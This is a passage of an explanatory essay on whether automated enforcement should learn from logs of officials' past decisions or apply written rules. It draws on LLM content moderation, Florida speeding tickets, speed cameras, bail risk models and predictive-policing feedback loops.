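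The drafter may be a language model. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system in which a model takes a short description of a domain, searches the web and writes the policy. On a test of advertisement moderation, replacing an expert's section with one of these drafts kept much of the section's benefit in several domains. But the test measured whether a second model made more accurate decisions with the draft in its prompt, so a draft can pass even if nobody answerable for the platform's rules has decided to adopt it.

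Davis would have had a fair reply to the worry about prompt writers. Ten thousand moderators interpreting "hateful" each use their own discretion, mostly out of sight, while a prompt writer interprets it once, in writing, for everybody. Others can read the prompt and argue about it before it affects anyone. That is close to what Davis meant by confining and structuring discretion, but it works only if the platform publishes the prompt. If the platform publishes a one-line ban on hate and keeps a ten-page prompt to itself, it judges users by a rule they can't see, and the written rules lose their first advantage over the log of past decisions.

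Publishing everything also has a drawback. Davis admired the US federal tax regulations, which ran to over four thousand pages of fine print, but he accepted that people would rebel if they had to apply excessively detailed rules. A machine wouldn't have that problem, so an agency could in principle replace "reasonable speed" with several hundred conditions covering rain, schools and roadworks, but drivers would still have to learn them. Willner and Chakrabarti concede that policies written for models can be burdensome to maintain and hard for people to read. Making rules more exact for a model may therefore make them less useful to the people they govern.

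### Following a change of policy

An invented example shows what each kind of model needs when a rule changes. A platform bans posts that call for violence against people because of their religion, race or disability. On Monday it extends the ban to posts that call for excluding people on the same grounds, for instance from a neighbourhood. (The policies that Palla and colleagues tested include a similar step.) Of the platform's 100,000 labelled posts, about 2,000 call for exclusion without violence, and reviewers correctly labelled these as allowed under the old rule.

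Suppose that reviewers now see 20 such posts a day and label them as violations. If engineers retrain a decision-trained model every day and weight all the labels equally, its estimate for a post of this type after *t* days is roughly

20*t* / (2,000 + 20*t*).

Thirty days after the change, the estimate is 0.23. It reaches 0.5 on day 100. If the model has replaced most of the reviewers and its own verdicts go into the log, the estimate may never reach 0.5, because each post the model leaves up becomes another example of the old rule.

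The platform can speed this up by relabelling, but first it has to find the 2,000 posts. Reading all 100,000 at a minute each would take 1,667 hours. A language model could now read them far faster, but the new labels would then come from its reading of the new rule, so the classifier would be learning indirectly from the written rule.

The platform updates a rule-reading model by adding two words to its prompt. It still has to check whether the model applies them correctly, and Palla and colleagues note that this usually means comparing the model's decisions with people's. Labelling 500 new test posts at the same pace would take a little over eight hours.

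| Kind of model | Where the old rule persists | What the platform has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-trained | In 2,000 labels and the weights fitted to them | Find and relabel the posts, then retrain, or wait about 100 days |
| Outcome-trained (predicts whether users will report a post) | Nowhere, since its labels never depended on the rule | Decide whether the prediction is still useful |
| Rule-reading | In the test set | Edit the policy and label about 500 test posts |

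At Google Ads, the saving is real but partial. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which experts and a language model write short descriptions of images that break a policy and of images that don't. The system flags an advert if its image matches clearly more descriptions of the first sort. Launching a policy this way requires no training, and Luo and colleagues report that policies go from definition to launch faster. But they use labelled images to weed out bad descriptions, and unclear images go to a language model that has had extra training, then to people. When the policy changes, somebody has to check that the labels on those images are still right.

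The log is slow to change partly because of how engineers store it, too. *Case as Judge* keeps past cases as a searchable library instead of compressing them into model weights. A new post is compared with the library, and each sufficiently similar case counts as a vote for its current label. To follow a new policy, the operator relabels the affected cases instead of retraining the models. In the example, someone would still have to find up to 2,000 posts.

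Being able to change a rule quickly isn't always good. Constant change was one of Rex's failures. A log of past decisions takes months to shift, which at least gives people time to notice, whereas an operator can edit a prompt ten times in a week without telling anyone. Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy", a record of every edit and the reason for it, though they admit that documenting each trivial change would be a burden and that trivial changes can alter decisions.

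### Checking a verdict against a clause

A restaurant owner who is told "your fridge was at 7°C and clause 4 sets a limit of 5°C" can dispute the reading, argue that clause 4 doesn't cover drinks fridges or point to an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a right to hear reasons that respond to the evidence and arguments among the usual procedural requirements of the rule of law. *The Rule of Law and Equality* treats this as part of publicity, which requires officials to explain on request how they applied the rules and to let people argue about how the rules apply to them.

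Models that read the rules can set out their verdicts in steps, so a reviewer who disagrees can see which step to dispute. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* tells the model to mark each policy true or false in turn, then give a final assessment.

However, the reason a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. A language model writes its explanation the way it writes any other text, so the explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. In the playlist experiment, two versions of a policy with the same meaning led to different verdicts on the same request. The clause cited there cannot fully explain either verdict, because it was in both versions.

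The best defence is that a reason can justify a verdict without having caused it. If the fridge was at 7°C and the limit is 5°C, the owner broke the rule, however the model reached its verdict, and an appeal body can confirm this from the file. That is probably enough for a single case, at least where the clause is precise.

Checking each verdict against the written rules can miss unfairness across many cases. Suppose that 1,000 posts in each of two dialects break the same clause, and the model removes 900 in one dialect and 500 in the other. It cites the right clause for all 1,400 removals, and each would survive an appeal. The unfairness is in the 600 violations that stayed up, 500 of them in one dialect, and can't be seen in any single verdict. Reiss made a similar point about civil rights agencies, which often find it easier to show that an employer discriminates than to show how it happened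 to a particular person. To detect this, the platform has to record what its enforcer did with every post, including those it left up, and have people check a sample from each dialect.

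## A speed limit learned both ways

Speeding is a simple offence on which to compare past decisions with written rules, because the limit and the driver's speed are both numbers and the driver's intent doesn't matter. But much of what Florida's officers did doesn't show up in their speeding tickets, and 52 programmers who coded the same speed limits couldn't agree whether one commuter deserved no tickets or hundreds.

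### Florida's tickets at 9 mph over the limit

A Florida officer who stops a speeding driver usually knows the car's speed but can write a lower one on the ticket. In most of the state's counties, the fine is $135 for driving 9 mph over the limit and $205 for 10 mph or more, according to UCLA Economics' *Racial Bias in Policing*. An officer who wants to give a driver a break therefore writes 9 mph over the limit.

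In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), the economists Goncalves and Mello measured how often this happens and who benefits, using about 2.1 million speeding tickets that the Florida Highway Patrol wrote between 2005 and 2015. Over 30% of the tickets were for exactly 9 mph over the limit and less than 1% were for 8 or 10, according to their summary in EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021). Tickets for 9 mph over made up 34% of those given to white drivers and 25% of those given to Black and Hispanic drivers.

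Their method is a form of what economists call bunching estimation, because it starts from a suspicious bunch of cases just below a threshold. The bunch of tickets at 9 mph over the limit must come from officers who write down a lower speed than the one they saw. If drivers caused it by deliberately keeping to 9 mph over, it would show up in every officer's tickets, but about a third of the officers have no bunch.

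The strict third also help with a harder problem, which is that the log doesn't contain the true speeds. In the American Economic Association's *More than a few bad apples* (2021), Mello said that he and Goncalves use these officers as a "speed gun". Their tickets show how fast stopped drivers were going, if strict and lenient officers stop similar drivers. The 2018 draft of the paper supports this assumption. Goncalves and Mello found that strict officers write about as many tickets a day as lenient ones and that, after accounting for place and time, a driver's characteristics hardly predict which kind of officer makes the stop.

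They then compared how much each group gains from meeting a lenient officer. If *p* is the share of tickets at 9 mph over, the estimate is

(*p*[white, lenient] − *p*[white, strict]) − (*p*[minority, lenient] − *p*[minority, strict]).

Subtracting the strict officers' shares allows for drivers who really were doing 9 mph over, and leaves a gap of about 6 percentage points in favour of white drivers. Minority drivers were going slightly faster when stopped, which might explain part of the gap, but in their online appendix Goncalves and Mello attribute only about 11% of it to speed, or 41% under their most extreme assumption. Repeating the comparison for each officer, they estimate that 42% of all officers discriminate, as do about 70% of those who give discounts.

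The table applies the two shares to 1,000 tickets in each group. It uses a $205 fine for every ticket not written at 9 mph over, although the fine rises again at higher speeds.

| | White drivers | Minority drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets at 9 mph over ($135 each) | 340 | 250 |
| Other tickets ($205 each) | 660 | 750 |
| Total fines | $181,200 | $187,500 |

Minority drivers get 90 fewer tickets at the lower fine and pay $6,300 more. Discrimination by individual officers explains only part of this. In the 2018 draft, the difference between drivers stopped in the same place and period is about 4 percentage points for an average stop, which would be 40 of the 90 tickets. Much of the rest arises because minority drivers drive more often in counties where officers are strict with everyone.

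### What a model would learn from these tickets

In the earlier fridge example, the log recorded the true temperature, and an inspector's leniency appeared in it as a warning. A Florida speeding ticket doesn't show leniency when the officer grants it by writing down a lower speed. Suppose two drivers pass an officer at 17 mph over the limit, and the officer writes 9 on one ticket and 17 on the other. The log lists one driver who went 9 mph over and paid $135, and another who went 17 mph over and paid $205. Both fines match the official schedule. In the earlier notation, the speed is recorded as part of *x*, the facts, even though it partly reflects *D*, the officer's decision.

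What a model learns from the log depends on how its builder uses the recorded speed. A model that predicts the fine from that speed will learn the schedule exactly. If it were connected to a radar gun, it would fine both drivers $205, so an agency that trained it on the log to preserve its officers' leniency would lose all of that leniency.

Suppose instead that the model predicts the recorded speed from the other details on the ticket, such as the driver, the car and the road. It will predict 9 mph over the limit more often for white drivers. The model has copied the leniency and the racial gap, but both look like facts about who drives more slowly. A common fairness check, which compares the fines of white and minority drivers with the same recorded speed, wouldn't reveal this because those drivers paid the same fines.

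Fewer than 2% of the strict officers' tickets are at 9 mph over. If the true share is the same among drivers stopped by other officers, then at least 320 of the 340 white drivers in the table, and at least 230 of the 250 minority drivers, were going faster than the speeds on their tickets. Nobody can tell which drivers these were, so the individual records can't be corrected. A builder could train on the strict officers' tickets alone. The speeds would be more accurate, but there would be no leniency to learn from.

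Deleting the biased officers' tickets isn't a good solution either. Officers who discriminate are too common to treat as outliers, and Mello told the American Economic Association that very biased officers also tend to be very lenient. When he and Goncalves simulated firing the most biased officers, the overall gap barely narrowed, because minority drivers also encountered fewer lenient officers. Dropping the same officers from the training data would probably have a similar effect.

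The patrol could avoid most of this by storing the measured speed next to the charged one. The records would then show every discount and who received it. The measured speeds would still need some care. Charged speeds more than 9 mph over the limit cluster at multiples of five, which Goncalves and Mello attribute to officers often estimating the speed without a radar gun.

### Drivers who never got a ticket

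More accurate tickets would still omit the drivers who got a warning and those whom nobody stopped. To study those drivers, researchers need to know how fast people drive even when no officer records it. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal, Brandon and colleagues (2025) used phone locations, recorded every ten seconds, from 222,838 Florida drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft. They calculated each car's speed from the distance between successive locations, then matched the drivers to official records of speeding tickets.

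Minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers going the same speed, and they paid 23 to 34% more in fines.

Aggarwal and colleagues found no evidence that differences in accidents or repeat offences could explain the gap, and they conclude that it reflects animus. Their finding counts against the innocent explanation that officers were following a sensible unwritten rule, such as targeting the drivers most likely to crash. The data can't rule out every alternative, because phone locations don't show whether a driver was tailgating or had a broken light. But to explain the gap, any such factor would have to be considerably more common among minority drivers without leading to more accidents.

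The evidence has other weak points. The Lyft drivers received only about 1,400 speeding tickets, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), and people who drive for a living have a strong reason to avoid them. Most drivers' race was estimated by a model that used their photos and names, among other things. The researchers also estimated the speed behind each ticket by taking the highest speed they found in the minutes before the stop, giving priority to roads whose limit matched the one on the ticket.

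In both Florida studies, the log alone would have made enforcement look more even than it was. Correcting this required either a private company's data or officers who never gave discounts, and an agency that wants to train a model on its own tickets may have neither.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

A program that applies the written limit to a measured speed avoids these problems, because it needs neither past tickets nor the driver's identity. However, someone has to write the program. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, is the study in which a commuter could collect over 500 tickets in an hour. The researchers recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and compiled a file of the speed limits along the route. They gave both to 52 programmers, who each worked alone on a program to detect violations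 and issue mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*.

The programmers were computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point, and their instructions differed by group. According to the paper's description, quoted in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy. Students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes the variation to the assumptions programmers had to make, including whether to punish every violation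 or follow the law's intent and tolerate minor ones.

A short hypothetical drive shows how quickly such assumptions accumulate. The limit is 50 mph, and a sensor takes ten readings: 49, 51, 52, 50, 53, 57, 58, 51, 49 and 52.

| What the programmer decides | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 50 is an offence | 7 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 50 is one offence | 3 |
| The same, after subtracting 2 mph from each reading for sensor error | 1 |
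| The same, with a tolerance of 10 mph | 0 |

All four programs enforce a limit of 50 mph, and nothing in the words "speed limit 50" favours one over the others.

The text did not specify when one offence ends and the next begins. This had never mattered before, but the programmers had to decide it because a sensor records speed continuously. They could count a new offence each time the car went back over the limit, or only if it had first stayed below the limit for a minute. They also had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was worse than a short one.

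Errors can come from sources other than the speedometer. In the experiment, the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no margin would fine a driver who was trying to comply. The recorded limit can also be wrong. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that drives at 15 mph on a freeway because a repair crew left an electronic construction sign in place. An enforcement program reading the same sign would ticket everyone else on the road.

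A programmer might use the log to decide how much speeding to tolerate, but Florida's log would be misleading. State law sets fines only for speeds more than 5 mph over the limit, and Goncalves and Mello think officers rarely stop anyone going less than 10 mph over. Tickets become common at 9 mph over, but most of the drivers with that speed on their tickets were going faster. A programmer who took 9 as the officers' threshold would therefore ticket drivers whom officers normally leave alone.

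According to Robohub, when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and that one wanted a secret exemption for herself.

A written speed limit may still suit automatic enforcement, because the missing decisions are few and an agency could settle them in a page or two. The researchers recommended a software specification and rigorous testing for this reason. Robohub reports that they also warned against leaving such details to outside contractors, since someone with the authority to make rules should decide them. Existing cameras depend on similar choices. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes, as Hartzog and colleagues point out, and a driver can't learn this from the colour of the light.

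A more recent experiment suggests that involving a lawyer may not be enough. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that advises the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Most of the tools gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when a law student had helped, and the participants didn't notice the errors. They were students working to a short deadline, on a statute much less precise than a speed limit. But a team that can't see its own mistakes won't correct them by rereading the code, so it needs test cases with answers that somebody else has worked out.

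### Disparities that remain with cameras

Once a city has made these choices, speed cameras can apply them without an officer deciding whom to stop. In Chicago, cameras treat drivers of different races much more evenly than the police do. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, published in 2024, used phone location data to estimate who drives on each road, as UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains. On a street where half the drivers were white, white drivers received just under half of the camera tickets but accounted for less than 20% of police stops, according to the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police*.

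The comparison isn't exact. Police stop drivers for many reasons besides speeding, and the researchers had to estimate the race of the drivers the cameras caught. Still, such a large difference is hard to explain by measurement alone, and it agrees with the Florida evidence that officers' choices add a lot to racial disparities.

But the cameras don't eliminate the disparities. The same study found that Black drivers were more likely to get camera tickets whatever the share of white drivers on the road. ProPublica's *Chicago's "Race-Neutral" Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* reported disparities across the city. Streetsblog USA's *When Speed Cameras Are Racist* (2022) notes that critics pointed out that ProPublica's analysis relied on the racial make-up of the ZIP codes where tickets were sent. A ZIP code can't show who was driving, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

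In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a report for the city, Sutton and Tilahun identify several ways automated tickets can reinforce inequality, including through the location of the cameras and the structure of fines and fees. Location matters even if every camera is accurate. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equally fast traffic and each camera issues 100 tickets a week. If the city puts three cameras in the first neighbourhood and one in the second, residents of the first will get roughly three times as many tickets, all of them correct. Florida has a similar problem with where its officers are assigned. In Goncalves and Mello's simulations, reassigning lenient officers to areas with more minority drivers closed almost the whole gap in discounts.

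Unequal numbers of tickets don't prove that cameras are in the wrong places. Chicago's speed cameras reduced the expected number of fatal and serious crashes by 15% between 2015 and 2017, according to the same city report, though not at every site. If a neighbourhood has more cameras because it had more crashes, its residents get more tickets but probably also more protection. This doesn't justify the extra tickets from a camera that hasn't made its road safer.

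Penalties for unpaid tickets can add to the inequality. In Florida, a driver who hasn't paid a speeding ticket or requested a court date within 30 days loses their licence, and driving without it is a crime with a fine of at least $300. Goncalves and Mello estimate from ZIP-code incomes that the white drivers in their data earned about $15,100 more on average than the Black drivers. Even if a camera fines every driver the same $205, a ticket can cost a poorer driver who can't pay in time much more than that.

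Aggarwal and colleagues suggest using appropriately located cameras to reduce selective enforcement. But a speed limit doesn't determine which locations are appropriate, even if a program enforces it perfectly. To check whether its cameras are in reasonable places, a city would have to compare the tickets with crash records and with data on everyone who uses each road, because the tickets cover only drivers who were speeding past a camera.

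## Whether officials' bias passes into the model: evidence from risk assessment

Rambachan and Roth tested the common worry, often shortened to "bias in, bias out", that a model trained on enforcement records must repeat the officials' prejudices. Using police searches as their example, they found that whether it does depends on what the label records and on how the builder handles people the police never searched.

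### Three models from one set of searches

The builder in their set-up knows the search decision, *D*, for everyone, but knows whether someone carried contraband, *Y*, only for the people whom officers searched. The builder can therefore train a model to predict *D* for everyone, to predict *Y* × *D* for everyone (which treats people as innocent unless a search found something on them), or to predict *Y* using data from the searched people alone.

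An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. Groups A and B have identical files. In each group, half the people have a 0.4 probability of carrying contraband and half have a 0.1 probability, so the average is 0.25. Only officers can tell which half someone is in. They search members of A whose probability is above 0.3 and members of B whose probability is above 0.05, so they search the riskier half of A and everyone in B.

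| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the officer searched | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Whether a search found contraband, with unsearched people counted as innocent | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Whether a search found contraband, among searched people only | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The model of search decisions learns the bias directly, because officers search B twice as often. Counting unsearched people as innocent makes the bias harder to notice, because the label is now based on contraband. But the low-risk half of A has no recorded finds only because officers didn't search them, so B again seems riskier.

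Training only on people who were searched reverses the ranking. If officers had held B to the same threshold as A, they would have searched only its riskier half, and the estimate for B would also have been 0.40. Their prejudice led them to search B's low-risk half too, and those mostly fruitless searches pulled the estimate down to 0.25. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that as officers become more biased against a group, the risk that a model trained this way predicts for that group falls or stays the same.

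Bias reversal doesn't make the model fair. The two groups are equally risky, yet an agency that used these estimates to search everyone with an estimated risk above 0.3 would search all of A and none of B. The estimate for B is correct because officers searched everyone in that group. The estimate for A is too high because officers searched only the people in A who looked suspicious.

The reversal also occurs when prejudice leaves a model with fewer outcomes to learn from. Rambachan and Roth give the example of a hiring manager who demands more of Black applicants. The few who are hired are unusually good, so a model trained on employees' performance will overrate Black applicants with similar files. Bail should work the same way, because a judge prejudiced against a group releases only its safest-looking members, and their good behaviour makes the whole group look safe to the model.

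### When the reversal fails

The result depends on four assumptions, and changing the example shows what each one does.

The first is selective labels. If everyone walked through a scanner, the builder would know *Y* for everyone, and the estimate would be 0.25 for both groups no matter how prejudiced the officers were.

Officers must also know something the file omits. If the file recorded the suspicious behaviour, the model would give 0.4 to the riskier half of each group and 0.1 to the safer half of B. It would have no data on the safer half of A, but it would no longer rank one group above the other.

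The result requires prejudice to take the form of a taste for discrimination, in which officers assess everyone's risk equally well but act at a lower level of risk for one group. It still holds if their assessments contain random errors. It may not hold if officers rely on stereotypes or make larger errors for one group than for another, and Rambachan and Roth do not settle either case.

Finally, the outcome must be recorded without bias. Suppose officers ignore half the contraband they find on members of A. The estimate for A falls from 0.40 to 0.20, below B's 0.25, and the reversal disappears. This assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy in policing, since the people who choose whom to search also record what they find.

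Rambachan and Roth tried all three methods on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover over 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They selectively deleted searches to simulate different amounts of bias, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop so that these could stand in for *u*, the unrecorded facts. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on searched people put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the other two models put more. This confirms that the effect is large enough to see in realistic data, but it can't show that real officers meet the assumptions, because the researchers created the bias themselves.

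Removing race from the file doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. If other facts reveal race almost perfectly, each method gives the same result as before. If they reveal it only partly, the gap can widen or narrow.

### A model of defendants and a model of judges

The best-known test on real decisions, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), studied bail hearings for people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Its model, trained on outcomes, used the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race, to predict who would miss a court date. The judges had released 73.6% of defendants. If they had released the same share in order of predicted risk, lowest first, missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7%, from about 113 to 85 per 1,000 defendants. Alternatively, they could have jailed about 42% fewer people with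 no increase in missed court dates.

These figures involve releasing people whom the judges had jailed, and nobody knows whether those people would have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. In their example of how this could mislead, judges see gang tattoos that the files don't record, and never release a young person who has one. The young people they do release then make the jailed ones look safer than they are.

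They therefore calculated a worst case. At each level of predicted risk, they assumed that every defendant whom even the most lenient fifth of judges would have jailed would miss court if released. The model still kept 58.3% of its gain, or about 14% fewer missed court dates. Most of the gain remains because it comes mainly from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose court attendance is therefore known. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

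The model would have left the minority share of the jail population nearly unchanged, at 90.1% compared with 88.9% under the judges. Forcing it to match the judges' racial mix barely increased missed court dates. These results are reassuring about the policy, but they don't test whether the model reverses the judges' bias, which would require knowing how prejudiced the judges were.

Kleinberg and colleagues also built a decision-trained model, using only data on whom the judges jailed and none on who missed court. They could compare it with the judges because cases went largely to whichever judge was on duty, so strict and lenient judges heard similar cases. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 more people per 100 defendants than the most lenient fifth. The table shows what would have happened if a model had chosen the extra people to jail.

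| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Fall in missed court dates from jailing 6.6 more per 100 | Extra people jailed per 100 to get a fall of 9.9% |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 9.9% | 6.6 |
| The model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 |
| The model of missed court dates | 20.1% | 2.8 |

The model trained on judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves. Models trained on a single judge's cases also beat the judges, so pooling many judges' decisions does not fully explain the result. This is the same bootstrapping effect seen with the clinicians, but these officials saw much more than the file. Noise in the judges' decisions therefore hurt their performance more than meeting defendants helped it.

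But the decision-trained model reduced the number of extra people jailed by only half as much as the model trained on missed court dates. Its success also doesn't show that it was free of prejudice, because training a model on people's decisions (bootstrapping) removes the noise in those decisions but not the bias.

A log can also combine officials who apply different rules. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fitted small decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions) to the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For 17 of the 21, a tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. But the magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of cases overall, so a model that always predicted refusal would do nearly as well on average. The researchers also left out the cases that no good tree could explain, which ranged from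 2% to 33% of decisions depending on the magistrate.

Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of the cases they had left out. Every one involved a data error, a charge from outside the county or a personal detail missing from the database, so none looked purely arbitrary. The differences between magistrates are more worrying, because similar cases ended the same way 76% of the time before the same magistrate but only about 55% before different ones. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, so a model trained on both magistrates' decisions would learn a compromise that neither had ever applied.

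### Choosing the outcome

The New York model predicted missed court dates because state law required judges to consider only flight risk, the chance that a defendant wouldn't return to court. The model's label therefore came from a written rule. In most other states, judges are also supposed to consider public safety, so when Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the study on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large US counties, they had to predict either a missed court date or a new arrest. The gain at the same release rate was 18.8%.

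The choice of which outcome to predict has large effects. At the judges' release rate, the New York model trained on missed court dates would also have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those crimes would have reduced those arrests by 57.3%. More data cannot settle whether a court should prefer fewer missed hearings or fewer violent crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the choice of an outcome, and even the decision to predict at all, as normative.

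Outcome-trained models suit bail unusually well because the law gives bail a narrow purpose. Sentencing also involves deterrence, retribution and remorse, which court data don't measure. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a model that predicts reoffending better than a judge may not choose better sentences. The same concern applies to many fines and content removals. An agency that trains on outcomes avoids copying its officials' verdicts, but it must still rely on a text, or someone with authority, to determine which outcome the rule is meant to prevent.

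Predicting the right outcome may still not be enough for an official to decide what to do. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether cash bail would change it. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, distinguish four kinds of defendant: those who would be arrested again with or without cash bail, those who would not be arrested either way, those who would be arrested only without it, and those who would be arrested only with it. Two defendants can have the same score even though bail would prevent a new arrest for one and cause one for the other. This matters less for jail, which certainly prevents missed court dates, than for fines, warnings and bail.

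### Judges who overrule the score

The New York simulation assumed that judges would follow the model's advice, but in practice they often don't. In a randomised trial in four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues gave judges the Public Safety Assessment for some defendants and not for others. The judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained everything in those files, so *u* was close to empty.

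When the score recommended release, judges still set cash bail for about 80% of defendants if they had not seen the score and about 72% if they had. These decisions made up 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it. The score changed some decisions, but judges remained much harsher than it recommended. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which used preliminary data from an earlier trial of the same score, found even less effect, with little overall change in judges' decisions.

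Overruling a risk score makes sense if the judge has useful information that the model lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long used a risk score. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone wouldn't count as a mistake. To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, they used the near-random assignment of cases and extrapolated from judges who released more people.

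On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by overruling it at random.

Angelova and colleagues trained a model on judges' own decisions, much as Kleinberg's team had. The best judges outperformed the model and the others did worse than it. The best judges differed from the rest in their use of facts outside the file. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the best ones gave more to mental health, drug use and money. A model trained on past decisions would therefore probably improve on most of these judges but lose the advantage the best ones get from those outside facts. To keep that advantage,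 a court would have to start recording them.

Lack of feedback may be one reason so many judges do badly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that people in laboratory studies predict reoffending considerably worse when nobody tells them straight away whether they were right.

How a court presents a score also affects judges' decisions. Kentucky judges already received risk levels when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, without changing the predictions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50% in cases near the cut-off, although another version of the paper gives 30 to 40%. This is probably because judges who follow official advice take less of the blame if a released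 defendant commits a crime.

Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. A model that treats two groups identically can therefore still widen the gap between them if officials follow its advice more often for one group. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, judges in Virginia used a sentencing score at first but relied on it less over time, and they continued to consider defendants' age, gender and race.

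### Rearrest as a label

In these studies, "reoffending" usually means rearrest, which depends on police decisions as well as on the offence. In the Utah trial, for example, "new criminal activity" meant that police had arrested or cited the defendant for an offence that could lead to jail. Outcome-trained models may therefore pick up police bias, even though they are meant to avoid officials' bias by predicting what people do.

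Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, and police catch 60% of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood but only 30% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 12% and 6%, and a model trained on them will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. Bias reversal depends on unbiased outcomes, so it offers no protection here. The Florida officers who ticketed minority drivers more often at the same speed would distort a label based on citations in the same way.

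Missed court dates are a better label than arrests because the court knows who was absent, even if it has some choice about issuing a warrant. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, so biased arrests are unlikely to explain their findings. The national version of the New York study is more vulnerable to this bias because its model learned partly to predict whom the police would arrest.

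### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send patrols. These records resemble the search data with unsearched people counted as innocent, because a street without patrols will seem to have little of the crime that police discover themselves.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined this question using drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population matching the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as elsewhere.

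Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a leading vendor, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent patrols to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a further simulation, patrols discovered 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those crimes were added to the next day's data. The algorithm then predicted with steadily increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already chosen. Lum and Isaac conclude that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

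The study was a simulation, and a national survey may miss local differences in drug use. The study also doesn't show that software is worse than the people it replaces. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders studied Los Angeles and found about the same arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. This is fair evidence that the software didn't add bias, but one would expect the same result if it had inherited the analysts' bias.

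Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop mathematically. Imagine an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. With *n* balls for each area and true crime rates λ, the chance that the next new ball is for A is

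λ[A]*n*[A] / (λ[A]*n*[A] + λ[B]*n*[B]).

The correct share would be λ[A] / (λ[A] + λ[B]). But *n* counts past records, so old patrols influence new ones. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and the police never learn that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends every patrol to the second area.

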